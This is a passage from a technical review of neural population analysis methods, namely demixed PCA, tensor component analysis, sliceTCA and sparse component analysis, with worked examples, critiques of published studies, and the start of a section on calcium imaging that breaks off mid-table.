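In the squares task the interaction components were large, but Kobak and colleagues argue that they are really stimulus components. The second square appeared either in the same place as the first or directly opposite, and the monkey reported which. Suppose there are only two positions, with the first square at p = ±1, and let j be +1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch. The second square is then at p·j. A neuron that responds only to the second square's position has a response proportional to p·j, which averages to zero over either variable alone and so falls entirely into the interaction part. Describing the task by p and j therefore makes this neuron appear to mix position and decision nonlinearly.

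The rat recordings contain a similar case. A rat received water only if its choice matched the odour, so reward was the product of odour and choice, and the interaction components separated rewarded from unrewarded trials. Some did so before the water could have arrived. In the mixture task, one such component varied with the difficulty of the mixture, in opposite directions on correct and error trials, as one would expect of the rat's confidence in its choice. An interaction component can therefore be meaningful, but one has to work out what the combination of labels represents.

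Timing can also create components. The second and third decision components in the vibration task looked like the first and second derivatives of the leading one. Suppose that every neuron carries the same signal z(t) with its own weight aᵢ, but that its response is shifted by a small time τᵢ. Then, approximately,

yᵢ(t) = aᵢz(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢz(t) + aᵢτᵢz′(t)

The weights aᵢτᵢ differ from the weights aᵢ, so PCA or dPCA finds a second component with the time course z′(t), although there is only one signal. Such shifts are hard to avoid when neurons come from different sessions, because an animal's timing varies from day to day. For a bell-shaped signal with a standard deviation of 200 milliseconds, the spurious component has about 3% of the variance of the real one if the shifts have a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds, and about 10% if they have a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds. This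 is enough variance for the spurious component to rank among the weaker components of a typical analysis, which then finds more components than there are signals.

### Nearly perpendicular axes and no clusters of neurons

dPCA does not force the loadings of different variables to be perpendicular, but most of them nearly were. Across all recordings, the first 15 components included 277 pairs of axes that belonged to different parts, and 38 of these pairs (14%) were significantly non-orthogonal. Because the method does not impose orthogonality, Bayones and colleagues take such results, here and in later studies, as evidence that the brain keeps signals apart to reduce interference.

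Nearly orthogonal loadings for different variables are consistent with a brain that separates its signals, but also with one that assigns them to neurons at random. Two random directions in a space of N neurons have a cosine close to zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√N, and Kobak and colleagues used this as their baseline. With 832 neurons, a cosine above about 0.11 counts as significant, so pairs that pass as orthogonal are about as perpendicular as unrelated weights would be. This argument applies only to different variables, because dPCA makes the loadings of components within one part exactly perpendicular.

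The weights also look random. For each component, their distribution across neurons had a single peak at zero, with no separate group of neurons that carried the component. Kobak and colleagues then clustered the neurons by their weights on the first 15 components and found only one cluster in every recording.

Later studies mostly agree. *The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes* (Mouille, Gaillard and colleagues, 2025) also reports single-peaked weights, based on recordings from the frontal eye field of monkeys doing three tasks. Most recording sites contributed to both task and position. Bayones and colleagues describe neurons in two areas of monkey cortex that form a continuum when a nonlinear method arranges them in a plane by their responses. They caution that such plots can make distinct groups look continuous, so these results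 depend on checks with other settings.

### Limits, and how recent studies deal with them

dPCA needs variables with a limited number of values, and it needs data for every combination of them. The reply of Kobak and colleagues is that one can fill the gaps with a simple model of each neuron, such as a linear regression, and then run dPCA on the completed table. Lang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Linear and categorical coding units in the mouse gustatory cortex*, did this with 626 neurons from mice that tasted one of eight mixtures of sugar and salt and then licked left or right. The leading stimulus component ordered the mixtures by concentration, whatever the choice, and the leading choice component split into two groups, whatever the mixture.

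Mice were right on about 93% of trials with a pure taste, or roughly one error per session for each pure taste, so many sessions must have had no error trials for at least one of them. A model in which firing changes linearly with concentration supplied the missing values, and part of the orderly pattern on error trials may come from that assumption.

Continuous variables can be divided into bins. Golipour, Mozaffarilegha and colleagues recorded from the hippocampus of rats that ran along a track for water, with one of the reward sites changing between blocks of trials (*Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps*, 2026). They divided the track into 20 bins for each running direction. Two position components explained 40% of the variance, and one block component explained 5%. Blocks 1 and 3 had the same reward sites, and activity in block 1 was closer to activity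 in block 3 than in block 2 along the block axis. The fitting procedure partly accounts for this result, because it contrasted block 2 with the other two. Stronger evidence comes from silencing a thalamic area that connects the prefrontal cortex to the hippocampus, which reduced the separation along the block axis but left position decoding as accurate as before.

Demixed PCA also requires many neurons. Kobak and colleagues needed at least about 100 for satisfactory demixing, and they expect to need more with additional variables, because the number of interaction terms grows exponentially with the number of variables. When there are many variables, they recommend ordinary regression on single neurons instead.

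The method fails on some data, however many neurons are recorded. If the two neurons had the rates 10 + 3s + 3d and 10 + s + d, the stimulus and the decision would push them in the same direction. Any weighted sum of the rates would then depend only on s + d, so it could not separate the stimulus from the decision. This is an acknowledged failure case, because no linear method can demix variables whose main directions fully coincide.

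Labels also do not remove the rotation ambiguity within a single part. If the stimulus needs three components, dPCA picks perpendicular ones in order of variance, as PCA does. Kobak and colleagues found the second and third stimulus components of the vibration task hard to interpret for this reason. They suggested replacing the perpendicularity rule with another constraint, such as requiring each component to be active only during a limited stretch of the trial.

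## Tensor component analysis across neurons, time and trials

Demixed PCA treats the differences between trials with the same label as noise, including any effect of learning, fatigue or loss of interest. Tensor component analysis (TCA) uses no labels and keeps the trials apart. It treats the activity x(n, t, k) of neuron n at time t in trial k as a three-dimensional array, or tensor, and approximates it by a sum of components:

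x(n, t, k) ≈ Σᵣ w(n, r) b(t, r) a(k, r)

Component r has a weight for each neuron (w), a single time course within the trial (b), and an amplitude for each trial (a). Neurons therefore contribute to the component in the same proportions and with the same timing on every trial, and only its strength changes.

Suppose a group of neurons responds to a tone that predicts water, and the response doubles over 200 trials. TCA can describe this group with one component whose amplitudes climb from 1 to 2. TCA does not use the order of the trials, so shuffling them before fitting would give the same components with their amplitudes in shuffled order. A smooth rise in the amplitudes therefore comes from the recording, not from an assumption of the method, and the researcher can then compare it with the animal's behaviour.

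TCA's components cannot be rotated as freely as PCA's when signals change in strength by different factors, and this makes their amplitudes meaningful. Suppose two signals have loadings (3, 1) and (1, 3) and different time courses, b₁ and b₂, and the first doubles over the session while the second stays constant. A component that mixed them equally would have the time course b₁ + b₂ at the start and 2b₁ + b₂ at the end. TCA allows each component only one time course, so the mixture fits worse than the separate signals. If both signals doubled together, the mixture's time course would keep its shape and the components could again be rotated. Joseph Kruskal later gave a general condition under which the solution is unique.

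Tensor component analysis (TCA) uses a model that Richard Harshman published in 1970 as parallel factor analysis, and that Douglas Carroll and Jih-Jie Chang published the same year as canonical decomposition. Onken, Liu and colleagues (2016) tested a version of it, along with several related methods, on recordings from the salamander retina in *Using Matrix and Tensor Factorizations for the Single-Trial Analysis of Population Spike Trains*. Neuroscientists who use the name TCA usually cite a 2018 paper by Alex Williams and colleagues for the method.

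A recording of 100 neurons at 50 time points over 200 trials has a million data points. TCA with ten components describes it with 10 × (100 + 50 + 200) = 3,500 numbers. PCA with ten components, applied to the same trials laid end to end, takes 10 × (100 + 50 × 200) = 101,000, because each component can follow a new time course on every trial. The saving comes entirely from TCA's assumption that each component has a fixed time course, so it is useful only where that assumption roughly holds.

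### Fitting and checking the model

PCA and dPCA have closed-form solutions, but TCA does not. However, if one fixes two of the three sets of numbers, the third follows from ordinary linear regression. The usual fitting procedure, alternating least squares, exploits this:

1. Fill w, b and a with random numbers.
2. Hold b and a fixed, and regress each neuron's activity on the products b(t, r)a(k, r). In the example above, each neuron has 10,000 data points and ten regressors.
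3. Hold w and a fixed, and solve for b in the same way, one time point at a time.
4. Hold w and b fixed, and solve for a, one trial at a time.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the error stops falling.

No step can increase the error, but the procedure can get stuck at a poor solution that no step improves, so researchers run it from many random starts. In *Dynamic organization of cerebellar climbing fiber response and synchrony*, Hoang, Tsutsumi and colleagues (2023) tried every number of components from 1 to 20, with 100 starts for each, and kept the solution that appeared most often. Others keep the solution with the lowest error and measure how closely the rest resemble it. *Unexpected events trigger task-independent signaling in VIP and excitatory neurons of mouse visual cortex* (2025) repeated its whole analysis 100 times so that its conclusions would not depend on one decomposition.

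The number of components is harder to choose than in PCA, because adding one can change all the others. Hoang and colleagues chose four. Adding the fourth separated two kinds of response that had shared a component, and adding more only produced near-copies with slightly different time courses.

A more formal check is to fit the model to part of the data and measure how well it predicts the rest. Boucher, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Initial conditions combine with sensory evidence to induce decision-related dynamics in premotor cortex*, did this by holding out 25% of the tensor's entries at random positions. Every neuron, time point and trial keeps most of its entries this way, so the fit can still estimate all the weights and amplitudes. Holding out whole trials would not work as simply, because the model has no amplitude for a trial left out of the fit.

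But hiding scattered entries makes the test too easy. Smoothed firing rates change little from one time bin to the next, so a hidden entry usually has near-copies on both sides, and a model that has fitted the noise in those neighbours will also predict the noise in the hidden entry. Boucher and colleagues therefore added a stricter test, in which they hid all of one neuron's activity on 25% of the trials. Pellegrino, Stein and Cayco-Gajic (2024), in *Dimensionality reduction beyond neural subspaces with slice tensor component analysis*, hid blocks of consecutive time points lasting 150 milliseconds or a second, and scored only the interior of each block. In the premotor data, prediction was still improving at four components, the most that Boucher and colleagues tried, so neither of their tests gave an upper limit on the number of components.

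### Learning, reaction times and motivation

Hoang and colleagues studied climbing fibres, which carry signals into the cerebellum and make its Purkinje cells fire distinctive bursts. They imaged these signals in 17 mice that were learning to lick for water after one tone and to hold back after another. The tensor's dimensions were 6,445 cells, 50 time bins and four trial types, defined by the tone and whether the mouse licked. Four components accounted for about half the variance of the cells' smoothed responses, whereas shuffled data needed about 20.

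| Trials with the strongest activity | Time course after the tone | Share of cells with this as their main component |
|---|---|---|
| Correct licks | Peak at 200 ms | Rose with learning |
| Mistaken licks | Peak at 100 ms, mostly gone by 400 ms | Fell |
| Correct licks | Peak at about 300 ms, lasting up to 1 s | Fell |
| Correctly withheld licks | Similar to the component for mistaken licks | Rose |

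Some cells had large weights on several components, so single neurons showed mixing here too. Mice whose first-component cells became more synchronous also tended to time their licks more regularly.

The four components partly restate the experimenters' own categories. The third axis of the tensor was trial type, and three of the four types had their own components (the fourth, missed licks, evoked no response). With this design, the fitted amplitudes also can't be used to measure learning. The changes in the table come from the neuron weights, which Hoang and colleagues compared across sessions at different stages of training, with different cells at each stage.

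In the follow-up *Predictive reward-prediction errors of climbing fiber inputs integrate modular reinforcement learning with supervised learning*, Hoang, Tsutsumi and colleagues (2025) calculated a score for each trial. They filtered each cell's spikes with a component's time course, then multiplied by the cell's weight and by the component's weight for that type of trial. Because the last factor builds the preference for a trial type into the scores, they are informative mainly about differences between trials of the same type.

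Boucher and colleagues did fit TCA to single trials, separately for each of 44 sessions with 2 to 32 simultaneously recorded units. Two monkeys reached for a red or a green target, depending on which colour dominated a checkerboard, and could respond whenever they liked. The difficulty of the checkerboard explained only 12.4% of the variance in reaction time in one monkey and 1.5% in the other. With four TCA components, activity from before the checkerboard appeared explained more than 25%. Using other methods, the researchers also found that this early activity predicted how fast the monkey would respond but not which target it would choose.

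Handa, Fukai and Kurikawa (2024), in *Single-Trial Representations of Decision-Related Variables by Decomposed Frontal Corticostriatal Ensemble Activity*, recorded from a frontal motor area and the striatum, a deeper structure that receives input from it. Rats chose between two water spouts, and the rewarded side switched after every ten rewarded trials. The analysis used 15 components per session, a number taken from an earlier study. Across 14 sessions, the trial amplitudes of 166 of the 210 components differed between left and right choices. In one example, this difference started small and grew over the session.

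Handa and colleagues link such changes to motivation. The rats licked less and took longer breaks as the session went on, and the strength of left-right selectivity was correlated with the number of licks in 75% of the 166 components. These correlations are probably less impressive than they look, because both quantities came from a 30-trial window that moved forward one trial at a time. Neighbouring values therefore share 29 trials, and two slowly drifting series often correlate by chance. A result that the researchers had not anticipated is more convincing. Some components had different amplitudes when the rat switched sides than when it repeated its choice, although the movement and the reward were the same.

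The tensor's axes can be something other than neurons, time and trials. *Transformations of the spatial activity manifold convey aversive information in CA3* (2026), a study of the mouse hippocampus, used position along a track instead of time. It also replaced the neurons with principal components aligned across sessions, so that one tensor could include trials from before and after an unpleasant air puff was introduced. *Moculus* (2024), a virtual-reality study, applied TCA to neurons in mice learning to recognise an unpleasant zone, and found a ramp-like component about five times stronger in neurons that coded for that zone than in those that coded for a control zone. Researchers have also applied TCA to the hidden units of artificial networks, as in *Spiking Neural Network Models of Interaural Time Difference Extraction* (2025).

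### Simplest across neurons or across conditions

TCA assumes that activity is simple along all three axes at once. In *Tensor Analysis Reveals Distinct Population Structure*, Seely, Kaufman and colleagues (2016) measured which axis activity is simplest along. They used trial averages, so their third axis was the experimental condition.

They first rebuilt each neuron's responses, a table of conditions by times, as a weighted sum of a few basis tables. They then rebuilt each condition's responses, a table of neurons by times, from the same number of basis tables, and compared the errors. At a single moment the data form an ordinary matrix, which has as many independent rows as columns, so the two descriptions have the same number of degrees of freedom. They can differ only when the analysis covers a longer period.

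The activity was simplest across neurons in all three datasets from the primary visual cortex (V1) and across conditions in all four from the primary motor cortex (M1). In the recordings that Seely and colleagues describe in most detail, reconstruction from standard neurons was 33% better than from standard conditions in V1, and 68% worse in M1. They matched the numbers of neurons and conditions, and checked that filtering the responses did not reverse the preference. They also altered the V1 responses so that each neuron's responses looked much the same but the population was simplest across conditions, which shows that the difference doesn't follow from how single responses look.

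Two idealised models suggest an explanation. If the neurons respond linearly to a few external variables u, then

x(c, t) = Bu(c, t)

and each neuron's responses are a weighted sum of the time courses of those variables, however many neurons there are. If instead the population drives itself according to fixed rules, then

x(c, t + 1) = Ax(c, t), and so x(c, t) = Aᵗx(c, 0)

The same matrix A then governs every condition, and conditions differ only in their starting points. If those starting points span only a few dimensions, the activity in every condition can be reconstructed from a few fixed neuron-by-time matrices.

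Published models of the motor cortex behaved the same way. Two models in which neurons encoded hand movements were simplest across neurons, while three models with strong internal dynamics were simplest across conditions, as the recordings were. This is good evidence against the encoding models that Seely and colleagues tested, but it doesn't prove that the motor cortex generates its own activity. An input from elsewhere with the same few patterns in every condition, in different proportions, would also make the responses simplest across conditions.

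### Where a fixed pattern fails

TCA can need many components to fit even a simple sequence of neural activity. Suppose 100 neurons fire in pairs, one pair in each of 50 time bins, in the same order on every trial, and only the overall strength varies. One number per trial then captures everything that changes across trials. But each TCA component gives all its neurons the same time course, so the model needs 50 components, one for each pair. Because all 50 have the same trial amplitudes, TCA also loses its protection against rotation, and other sets of 50 components fit equally well.

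Drifting weights cause a similar problem. Suppose a response keeps its time course while the neurons' weights move in equal steps across trials from one pattern to another. TCA fits this exactly, but with two components that share a time course, one fading and one growing, which could easily be mistaken for two separate processes. If the weights change irregularly, TCA needs even more components.

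Onken and colleagues tested a close relative of TCA on simulated spikes with known patterns. Like TCA, their factorization separates groups of neurons from time courses, but it lets any group combine with any time course. This separation helped with noisy data when the true patterns fit it. When the neurons in each pattern fired together, at 30 spikes per second against a background of 2, the factorization recovered the patterns with a similarity of 87%, compared with 77% for a method that learned an unrestricted neuron-by-time matrix for each pattern. When the neurons fired in sequence, its similarity dropped below 61%, while the unrestricted method reached 80%.

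### Three classes of shared variation

SliceTCA, the method of Pellegrino and colleagues, relaxes the restriction. Each component is the product of a vector along one axis and an unrestricted table, or slice, over the other two:

x(n, t, k) ≈ Σᵣ u(n, r)A(t, k, r) + Σᵣ v(t, r)B(n, k, r) + Σᵣ w(k, r)C(n, t, r)

The three sums correspond to three classes of covariability, Pellegrino and colleagues' term for patterns shared across neurons, time or trials. A TCA component is the special case that belongs to all three classes. The last column of the table uses the earlier example of 100 neurons, 50 time points and 200 trials.

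| Component | Same on every trial | Changes from trial to trial | Numbers per component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron-slicing | Neuron weights | Time course | 10,100 |
| Time-slicing | Time course | Neuron weights | 20,050 |
| Trial-slicing | A separate time course for every neuron | One amplitude | 5,200 |
| TCA | Neuron weights and time course | One amplitude | 350 |

Using only neuron-slicing components is equivalent to PCA on concatenated trials, except that PCA also has a rule for choosing the axes. A single trial-slicing component can capture the sequence described above, and a single time-slicing component can capture the drifting response, even if the drift is irregular. The aim is to fit all three classes together, since one recording may contain more than one of them.

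Pellegrino and colleagues tested this on a simulated population with two inputs, a sensory signal whose weights changed with learning and a fluctuating signal with fixed weights. SliceTCA recovered both with two components, while PCA and TCA needed many more.

They then reanalysed recordings from a monkey that reached for targets either directly or around obstacles, and decoded its hand velocity from 182 motor and premotor neurons. Decoding from 12 neuron-slicing components was less accurate than decoding from the raw data. Twelve TCA components did better, and 12 trial-slicing components, which contained a different firing sequence for each kind of reach, did better still. Adding one time-slicing component revealed a signal that peaked about 100 milliseconds before the movement. This component carried little information about hand velocity, but its activity before the movement predicted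 the target, with an R² of 0.95 for direct reaches and 0.91 for curved ones.

In a second dataset, from the cerebellum and premotor cortex of a mouse, sliceTCA matched the accuracy of 18 TCA components with only six, though not necessarily with fewer parameters. At the sizes used in the table, three trial-slicing and three neuron-slicing components take 45,900 parameters, while 18 TCA components take 6,300. The six sliceTCA components may still be easier to interpret. One separated left from right turns, another separated correct trials from errors, and a third decayed slowly over the session.

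The third dataset covered six brain regions in a mouse making perceptual decisions. Time-slicing components contributed 62% of the reconstruction on average, so slow changes in the neurons' weights dominated this recording. Each neuron-slicing component belonged mainly to one region, although the method had no information about the neurons' locations. Each of the three analyses shows one session from one animal. Pellegrino and colleagues report the same general trends in other sessions but do not show those sessions.

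Like TCA, sliceTCA needs trials of equal length aligned to the same events. One trial-slicing component cannot capture a sequence whose start time varies across trials. Researchers can stretch or trim the trials first, but stretching assumes that the signals speed up and slow down with the behaviour.

The extra freedom also brings back the ambiguity that TCA avoids. Components of the same class can be rotated against each other, as in PCA, and activity can move between classes. For any vector z with one value per trial,

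u(n)A(t, k) + v(t)B(n, k) = u(n)[A(t, k) − v(t)z(k)] + v(t)[B(n, k) + u(n)z(k)]

The term that can move between classes, u(n)v(t)z(k), is exactly a TCA component, so the recording cannot determine whether it belongs with the neuron-slicing or the time-slicing components. Among all solutions that fit equally well, Pellegrino and colleagues choose the one with the smallest summed squares of the three classes' contributions. They then make the components within each class perpendicular and rank them by variance. This gives a unique answer by convention, much as PCA does. The procedure does not cover the nonnegative version of sliceTCA, which they used for the monkey's reaches.

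## Sparse component analysis of factors active at different times

Kobak and colleagues suggested settling the arbitrary choice of axes within a subspace by requiring each component to be active only during a limited part of the trial. Sparse component analysis (SCA) turns this idea into a general method that needs no labels. *Recovering the building blocks of separable computations from neural population activity* (Zimnik, An and colleagues, *Neuron*, 2026) starts from the flexibility of behaviour. An animal can prepare a movement slowly or quickly, cancel it, or chain it to another. If separate processes run on different schedules, the signals behind them, called factors, will not always be active together, and a mixture of two factors will be active for more of the time than either one alone.

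### The three terms of the cost

Let X have one row per neuron and one column per time point, as before. SCA computes the factors Z and a reconstruction X̂ as

Z = UX + b

X̂ = WZ + c

where the rows of U are the readout axes, the columns of W are the loadings, and b and c are constant offsets. The fit minimises

‖(X − X̂)G‖² + λ₁ Σ|z| + λ₂‖WᵀW − I‖²

This is the sparse autoencoder described earlier with fewer hidden units than neurons, an extra term, and no ReLU, so factors can be negative.

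The first term is the reconstruction error. The diagonal matrix G weights each time point, by default in inverse proportion to the summed squared activity at that time. Without these weights, the strong activity during a movement would dominate the fit over the weaker activity before it.

The second term, an L1 penalty, adds up the absolute values of all factors at all times. *Sparse component analysis* (Musacchio, 2026) works through the smallest example. If only the first of two factors is active, with the values (1, 0), the penalty is 1. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns the values into (0.71, −0.71) and raises the penalty to 1.41 without changing the reconstruction.

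The third term penalises overlap between loadings, which makes the fit less likely to split one process among several nearly parallel factors. As in a sparse autoencoder, the loadings have a fixed length, here 1.

Sparse PCA makes the loadings sparse, so each factor involves few neurons, whereas SCA makes the factors sparse in time and allows every neuron to contribute to every factor. In recordings from reaching monkeys, sparse PCA left different stages of the movement mixed, while three other methods separated them. Zimnik and colleagues scored how far each method's factors were confined to one stage, from 0 (spread evenly over three stages) to 2 (active in only one).

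| Method | What it optimises | Loadings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent component analysis (ICA) | Least mutual information between factors | No constraint on angles | 1.05 |
| PCA, then varimax rotation of the factors | Greatest variance across factors at each moment | Perpendicular | 1.12 |
| Nonnegative matrix factorization | Reconstruction without negative numbers | Nonnegative | 1.30 |
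| SCA | Reconstruction and sparse factors | Nearly perpendicular | 1.30 |

Nonnegative factorization matched SCA's score but captured much less of the variance, because it cannot represent a signal that rises for one posture and falls for another. The varimax method resembles SCA done in two steps, first finding the subspace and then rotating the axes within it. The SCA software offers it as a fast approximation.

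### How much overlap the method tolerates

Suppose two processes have perpendicular loadings, each is active at strength 1 for 100 milliseconds, and they overlap for τ milliseconds. On the true axes, each factor adds 100 to the L1 penalty, so the total is 200 regardless of τ.

Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives the factors (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2. While one process is active alone, both rotated factors have size 1/√2, which adds up to √2. While both are active, the first rotated factor is √2 and the second is zero, which again adds up to √2. At least one process is active for 200 − τ milliseconds, so the total is

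√2(200 − τ)

The sparsity penalty for the rotated axes equals the true axes' penalty of 200 when the overlap is τ = 200 − 200/√2, or about 58.6 milliseconds. With an overlap of 50 milliseconds, the rotated axes have a penalty of 212, so the true axes are sparser. With an overlap of 80 milliseconds, the rotated axes have a penalty of 170, and the sparsest solution has one factor for what the processes share and another for how they differ.

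For a rotation by θ, up to 45 degrees, the cost is 200 cos θ + (200 − 2τ) sin θ. This curve bends downwards, so its lowest point is at one end. For any partial overlap, however, both ends are local minima, so a fit that moves in small steps could stop at the wrong one. Zimnik and colleagues start from the PCA solution and report that random starts lead to nearly the same factors.

In the two-neuron example, the stimulus s and the decision d are both active in every condition, so they overlap completely. With loadings of length 1, their sparsity penalty is 6.3 per condition, compared with an average of 4.2 for the principal components. The principal components also have perpendicular loadings, so both the sparsity and orthogonality penalties favour these mixed axes over s and d.

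The relevant overlap is across the whole dataset, so an experimenter can reduce it by adding conditions in which only one process occurs. Zimnik and colleagues consider the limit acceptable, because if two processes nearly always coincide, only a new experiment can show that they are separate.

### Reaching

Zimnik and colleagues applied SCA to existing recordings from monkeys and worms, and to an artificial network trained on fifteen tasks. In the reaching task, monkeys touched a central point, saw one of eight targets, waited for a cue, reached, held their hand on the target, and returned when they chose. The researchers subtracted the average response across the eight directions, then used SCA to extract eight factors from the activity of 124 motor-cortex units in one monkey.

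Three factors were active mainly before a reach, three during it, and two while the monkey held its new posture. Each factor had more than 60% of its variance across directions in a single stage. The eight factors captured almost exactly as much variance as eight principal components computed with the same time weights, and predicted held-out neurons equally well, so the improvement came from the choice of axes.

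As a benchmark, the researchers used a supervised method and gave it the start and end times of each stage. The supervised factors for a single stage reconstructed SCA factors with an average R² of 0.93, PCA factors with 0.79, and randomly rotated axes with 0.72. With labels for preparation and movement but not posture, the supervised method did worse than SCA, mixing movement with posture. Demixed PCA mixed all three stages because they all depend on reach direction, so its labels put them in the same part of the data.

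Before the return reach, the posture factors fell roughly to baseline as preparatory activity briefly reappeared. With 24 factors instead of eight, one monkey's outward and return reaches shared some movement factors but not others, and the second monkey's shared few. The paper attributes the difference to the slower return, which was about half as fast in the second monkey. In Northwestern Medicine's *New Analytic Method Reveals ‘Building Blocks’ of Brain Activity*, Joshua Glaser, a senior author, says that the brain uses "the same underlying mechanism" for both reaches, a stronger claim than the data support.

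### Cycling and mating

In another task, monkeys turned a hand pedal forwards or backwards for between half a cycle and seven cycles. SCA again separated preparation, movement and posture. It also returned factors whose activity began about 500 milliseconds before the movement ended and depended on the cycling direction and the final position of the hand. Zimnik and colleagues call these stopping factors, but leave open whether the activity prepares the stop, carries it out, or both. The same factors were active in movements of four and seven cycles, with a longer middle phase in the longer movement.

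When monkeys cycled with either arm or both, most neurons responded to both arms, but SCA found one set of factors for the left arm and another for the right. Both sets were active during two-arm cycling, although most of these factors had less variance than expected from one-arm cycling. A few additional factors were active only when both arms moved.

The separation of the arms is impressive given how much their factors overlapped. The task had two kinds of two-arm cycling, in phase and out of phase, so each arm's factors overlapped with the other's in two-thirds of the conditions in which they were active. This exceeds the 58.6% limit for steady signals of equal strength. However, the weaker activity in two-arm cycling reduces the effective overlap, and the limit is only a rough guide for signals that vary in strength.

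The recordings from the worm *C. elegans* differ in that they come from single mating bouts without averaging, and researchers can identify the same neurons in different animals. Zimnik and colleagues fitted SCA separately to eight males, with 49 to 54 neurons each, and correlated every factor with every behaviour, such as turning or the onset of copulation. The best correlation averaged 0.47 for SCA factors and 0.37 for PCA factors. This comparison probably favours SCA, because behaviours that switch on and off suit sparse factors. The loadings are stronger evidence. Factors related to turning had large weights on PVV, a neuron that earlier work had shown to drive turning, and SCA loadings from one worm helped to predict the behaviour of others.

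### One direction of force, many factors

Amematsro, Trautmann and colleagues (2025), in *Motor cortex flexibly deploys a high-dimensional repertoire of subskills*, used SCA to ask how many separate processes motor cortex uses for a physically simple task. Two monkeys pressed on a fixed handle to steer a Pac-Man icon along a scrolling path of dots. The force always pointed the same way but had to follow 12 profiles in one monkey and 11 in the other, including slow ramps and fast oscillations.

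The two datasets contained 1,257 and 864 neurons. PCA needed more than 75 components to capture 90% of the variance in cortex, but only four for the motor units, the groups of muscle fibres each controlled by one spinal neuron. SCA found about 26 and 24 clear factors, and each force profile engaged only six or seven on average. Some factors were active when force rose slowly, others when it fell slowly or oscillated quickly. A slow oscillation engaged the factors for slow rises and then those for slow falls.

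Amematsro and colleagues then raised the sparsity penalty step by step. In cortex, the factors became sparser before the reconstruction error rose noticeably, as expected if sparse factors were already present in the data. In the motor units, the error rose before the factors became much sparser.

### The nonlinear version

Neurons cannot fire at negative rates, so a population driven by a smooth oscillation often contains clipped versions of that oscillation. A clipped sine wave includes oscillations at multiples of the original frequency, which a linear method needs extra factors to represent. Zimnik and colleagues therefore replaced the two linear maps with small neural networks, each with one hidden layer, and applied the orthogonality penalty to both layers of the network that reconstructs the activity. They describe the result as a sparse autoencoder with added orthonormality penalties.

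On the one-arm cycling data, this version reached an R² above 0.7 on held-out data with 10 factors, whereas the linear version needed 40. Both versions found factors for preparation, steady movement, posture and stopping. An autoencoder of the same size without the two penalties gave mixed factors and predicted held-out activity less well, especially with many factors. The paper suggests that the autoencoder overfitted and that sparsity was a useful constraint.

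A nonlinear network given the linear version's factors predicted activity almost as well as the full nonlinear method. This suggests that, in motor cortex, the nonlinearity is mostly in the step from factors to neurons, and that linear readouts are adequate for finding the factors.

### Splitting when loadings may overlap

The orthogonality penalty strongly affects how many factors a process appears to have. Suppose activity in outward reaches lies along the direction (1, 0) and activity in return reaches along (0.8, 0.6), both with strength 1. With perpendicular loadings, at best one reach uses a single factor, with an L1 penalty of 1, and the other uses both, with an L1 penalty of 1.4. Without the orthogonality penalty, each reach can have its own factor and an L1 penalty of 1, although the two directions are only 37 degrees apart.

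In the recordings, SCA with 24 factors and no orthogonality penalty assigned outward and return reaches largely separate sets of factors, although independent measurements showed that their activity overlapped considerably. As Zimnik and colleagues requested more factors, existing ones kept splitting into factors with increasingly similar loadings. ICA had the same problem. When they requested 50 factors, outward and return reaches shared 78% of SCA's movement factors but only 26% of ICA's, counting a factor as shared if its smaller variance was more than a quarter of its larger one. Sparse autoencoder researchers call a similar effect feature splitting.

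Exact orthogonality was not the best choice either. In one cycling monkey, it separated posture from preparation less completely. The penalty is a compromise, and the paper recommends relaxing it when separate processes can reasonably be expected to use overlapping directions.

### Can SCA invent factors?

Zimnik and colleagues argue that SCA is unlikely to find sparse factors that are not in the data, and Amematsro and colleagues say that it cannot. Every factor is a weighted sum of the recorded activity, and together the factors must reconstruct that activity. If the data have no sparse description, forcing one should increase the reconstruction error by more than it reduces the sparsity penalty.

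Several results, including those from the motor units, support this. Preparatory activity is roughly steady while a monkey waits for its cue, so SCA should not split it into early and late factors. When Zimnik and colleagues ran SCA on the waiting period alone, its factors were no more concentrated in one part of that period than PCA's (p = 0.68). SCA also found no factors specific to individual cycles of steady pedalling, in agreement with earlier studies of motor cortex.

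But the argument covers only changes that make the reconstruction worse. Rotating the axes within a subspace leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so the first term of the loss function cannot prevent a wrong rotation. When two processes overlap by more than the limit, SCA returns their common part and their difference, which are real features of the data but not the processes themselves. The controls are also fairly easy to pass. Motor unit activity has few dimensions and nearly all units follow the force, which leaves little room for spurious factors, and a nonsignificant difference in one short period is weak evidence that no difference exists.

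A harder test would simulate a population with as many dimensions as the cortical recordings and the same smoothness in time, but with every factor active throughout. If SCA still returned factors active at different times while capturing nearly as much variance as PCA, the claim would be false. In real data, a counterexample would be separate factors for two periods whose activity occupies the same subspace. Zimnik and colleagues report that they never found one.

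They also warn against greatly lowering the orthogonality penalty or raising the sparsity penalty until reconstruction worsens. For the cycling and worm data, they set the sparsity penalty to about ten times its default, near the point where accuracy begins to fall. Too few neurons cause the opposite error, because loadings that are orthogonal in the full population can overlap by chance in a small sample. With only 20 of the 124 units, some factors in the reaching task were active during both preparation and movement.

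## Extracting neurons from calcium imaging with ICA and constrained nonnegative factorization

The components extracted from calcium imaging are cells, so the results can be checked independently. Each cell has a position, a size and a shape, and an electrode can record it directly. Results from sparse component analysis have no such check, because nobody can independently count the preparatory factors in a monkey's motor cortex.

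In calcium imaging, neurons contain an indicator, a molecule that glows more brightly when it binds calcium. Calcium enters a neuron when the neuron fires, so each spike makes the cell brighten quickly and then fade slowly. A microscope films hundreds of cells at once, and the movie becomes a matrix Y with one row per pixel and one column per frame. At 512 × 512 pixels and 30 frames per second, an hour of recording gives Y 262,144 rows and 108,000 columns.

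Calcium imaging papers write the model X ≈ WZ as Y ≈ AC. Each column of A is a cell's image, called its footprint, and the matching row of C is the cell's brightness over time, called its trace. The footprints are the loadings and the traces are the components. Each pixel can mix light from several cells because the microscope flattens a slab of tissue into one image. Pixels also collect background glow, much of it from the neuropil, the dense mesh of fibres between cell bodies.

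### Two cells in three pixels

Suppose a movie is one row of three pixels. Cell 1 covers pixels 1 and 2, and cell 2 covers pixels 2 and 3. Each cell is active in 10 of 100 frames, independently of the other, and has brightness 1 when active.

| Active cells | Frames | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cell 1 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
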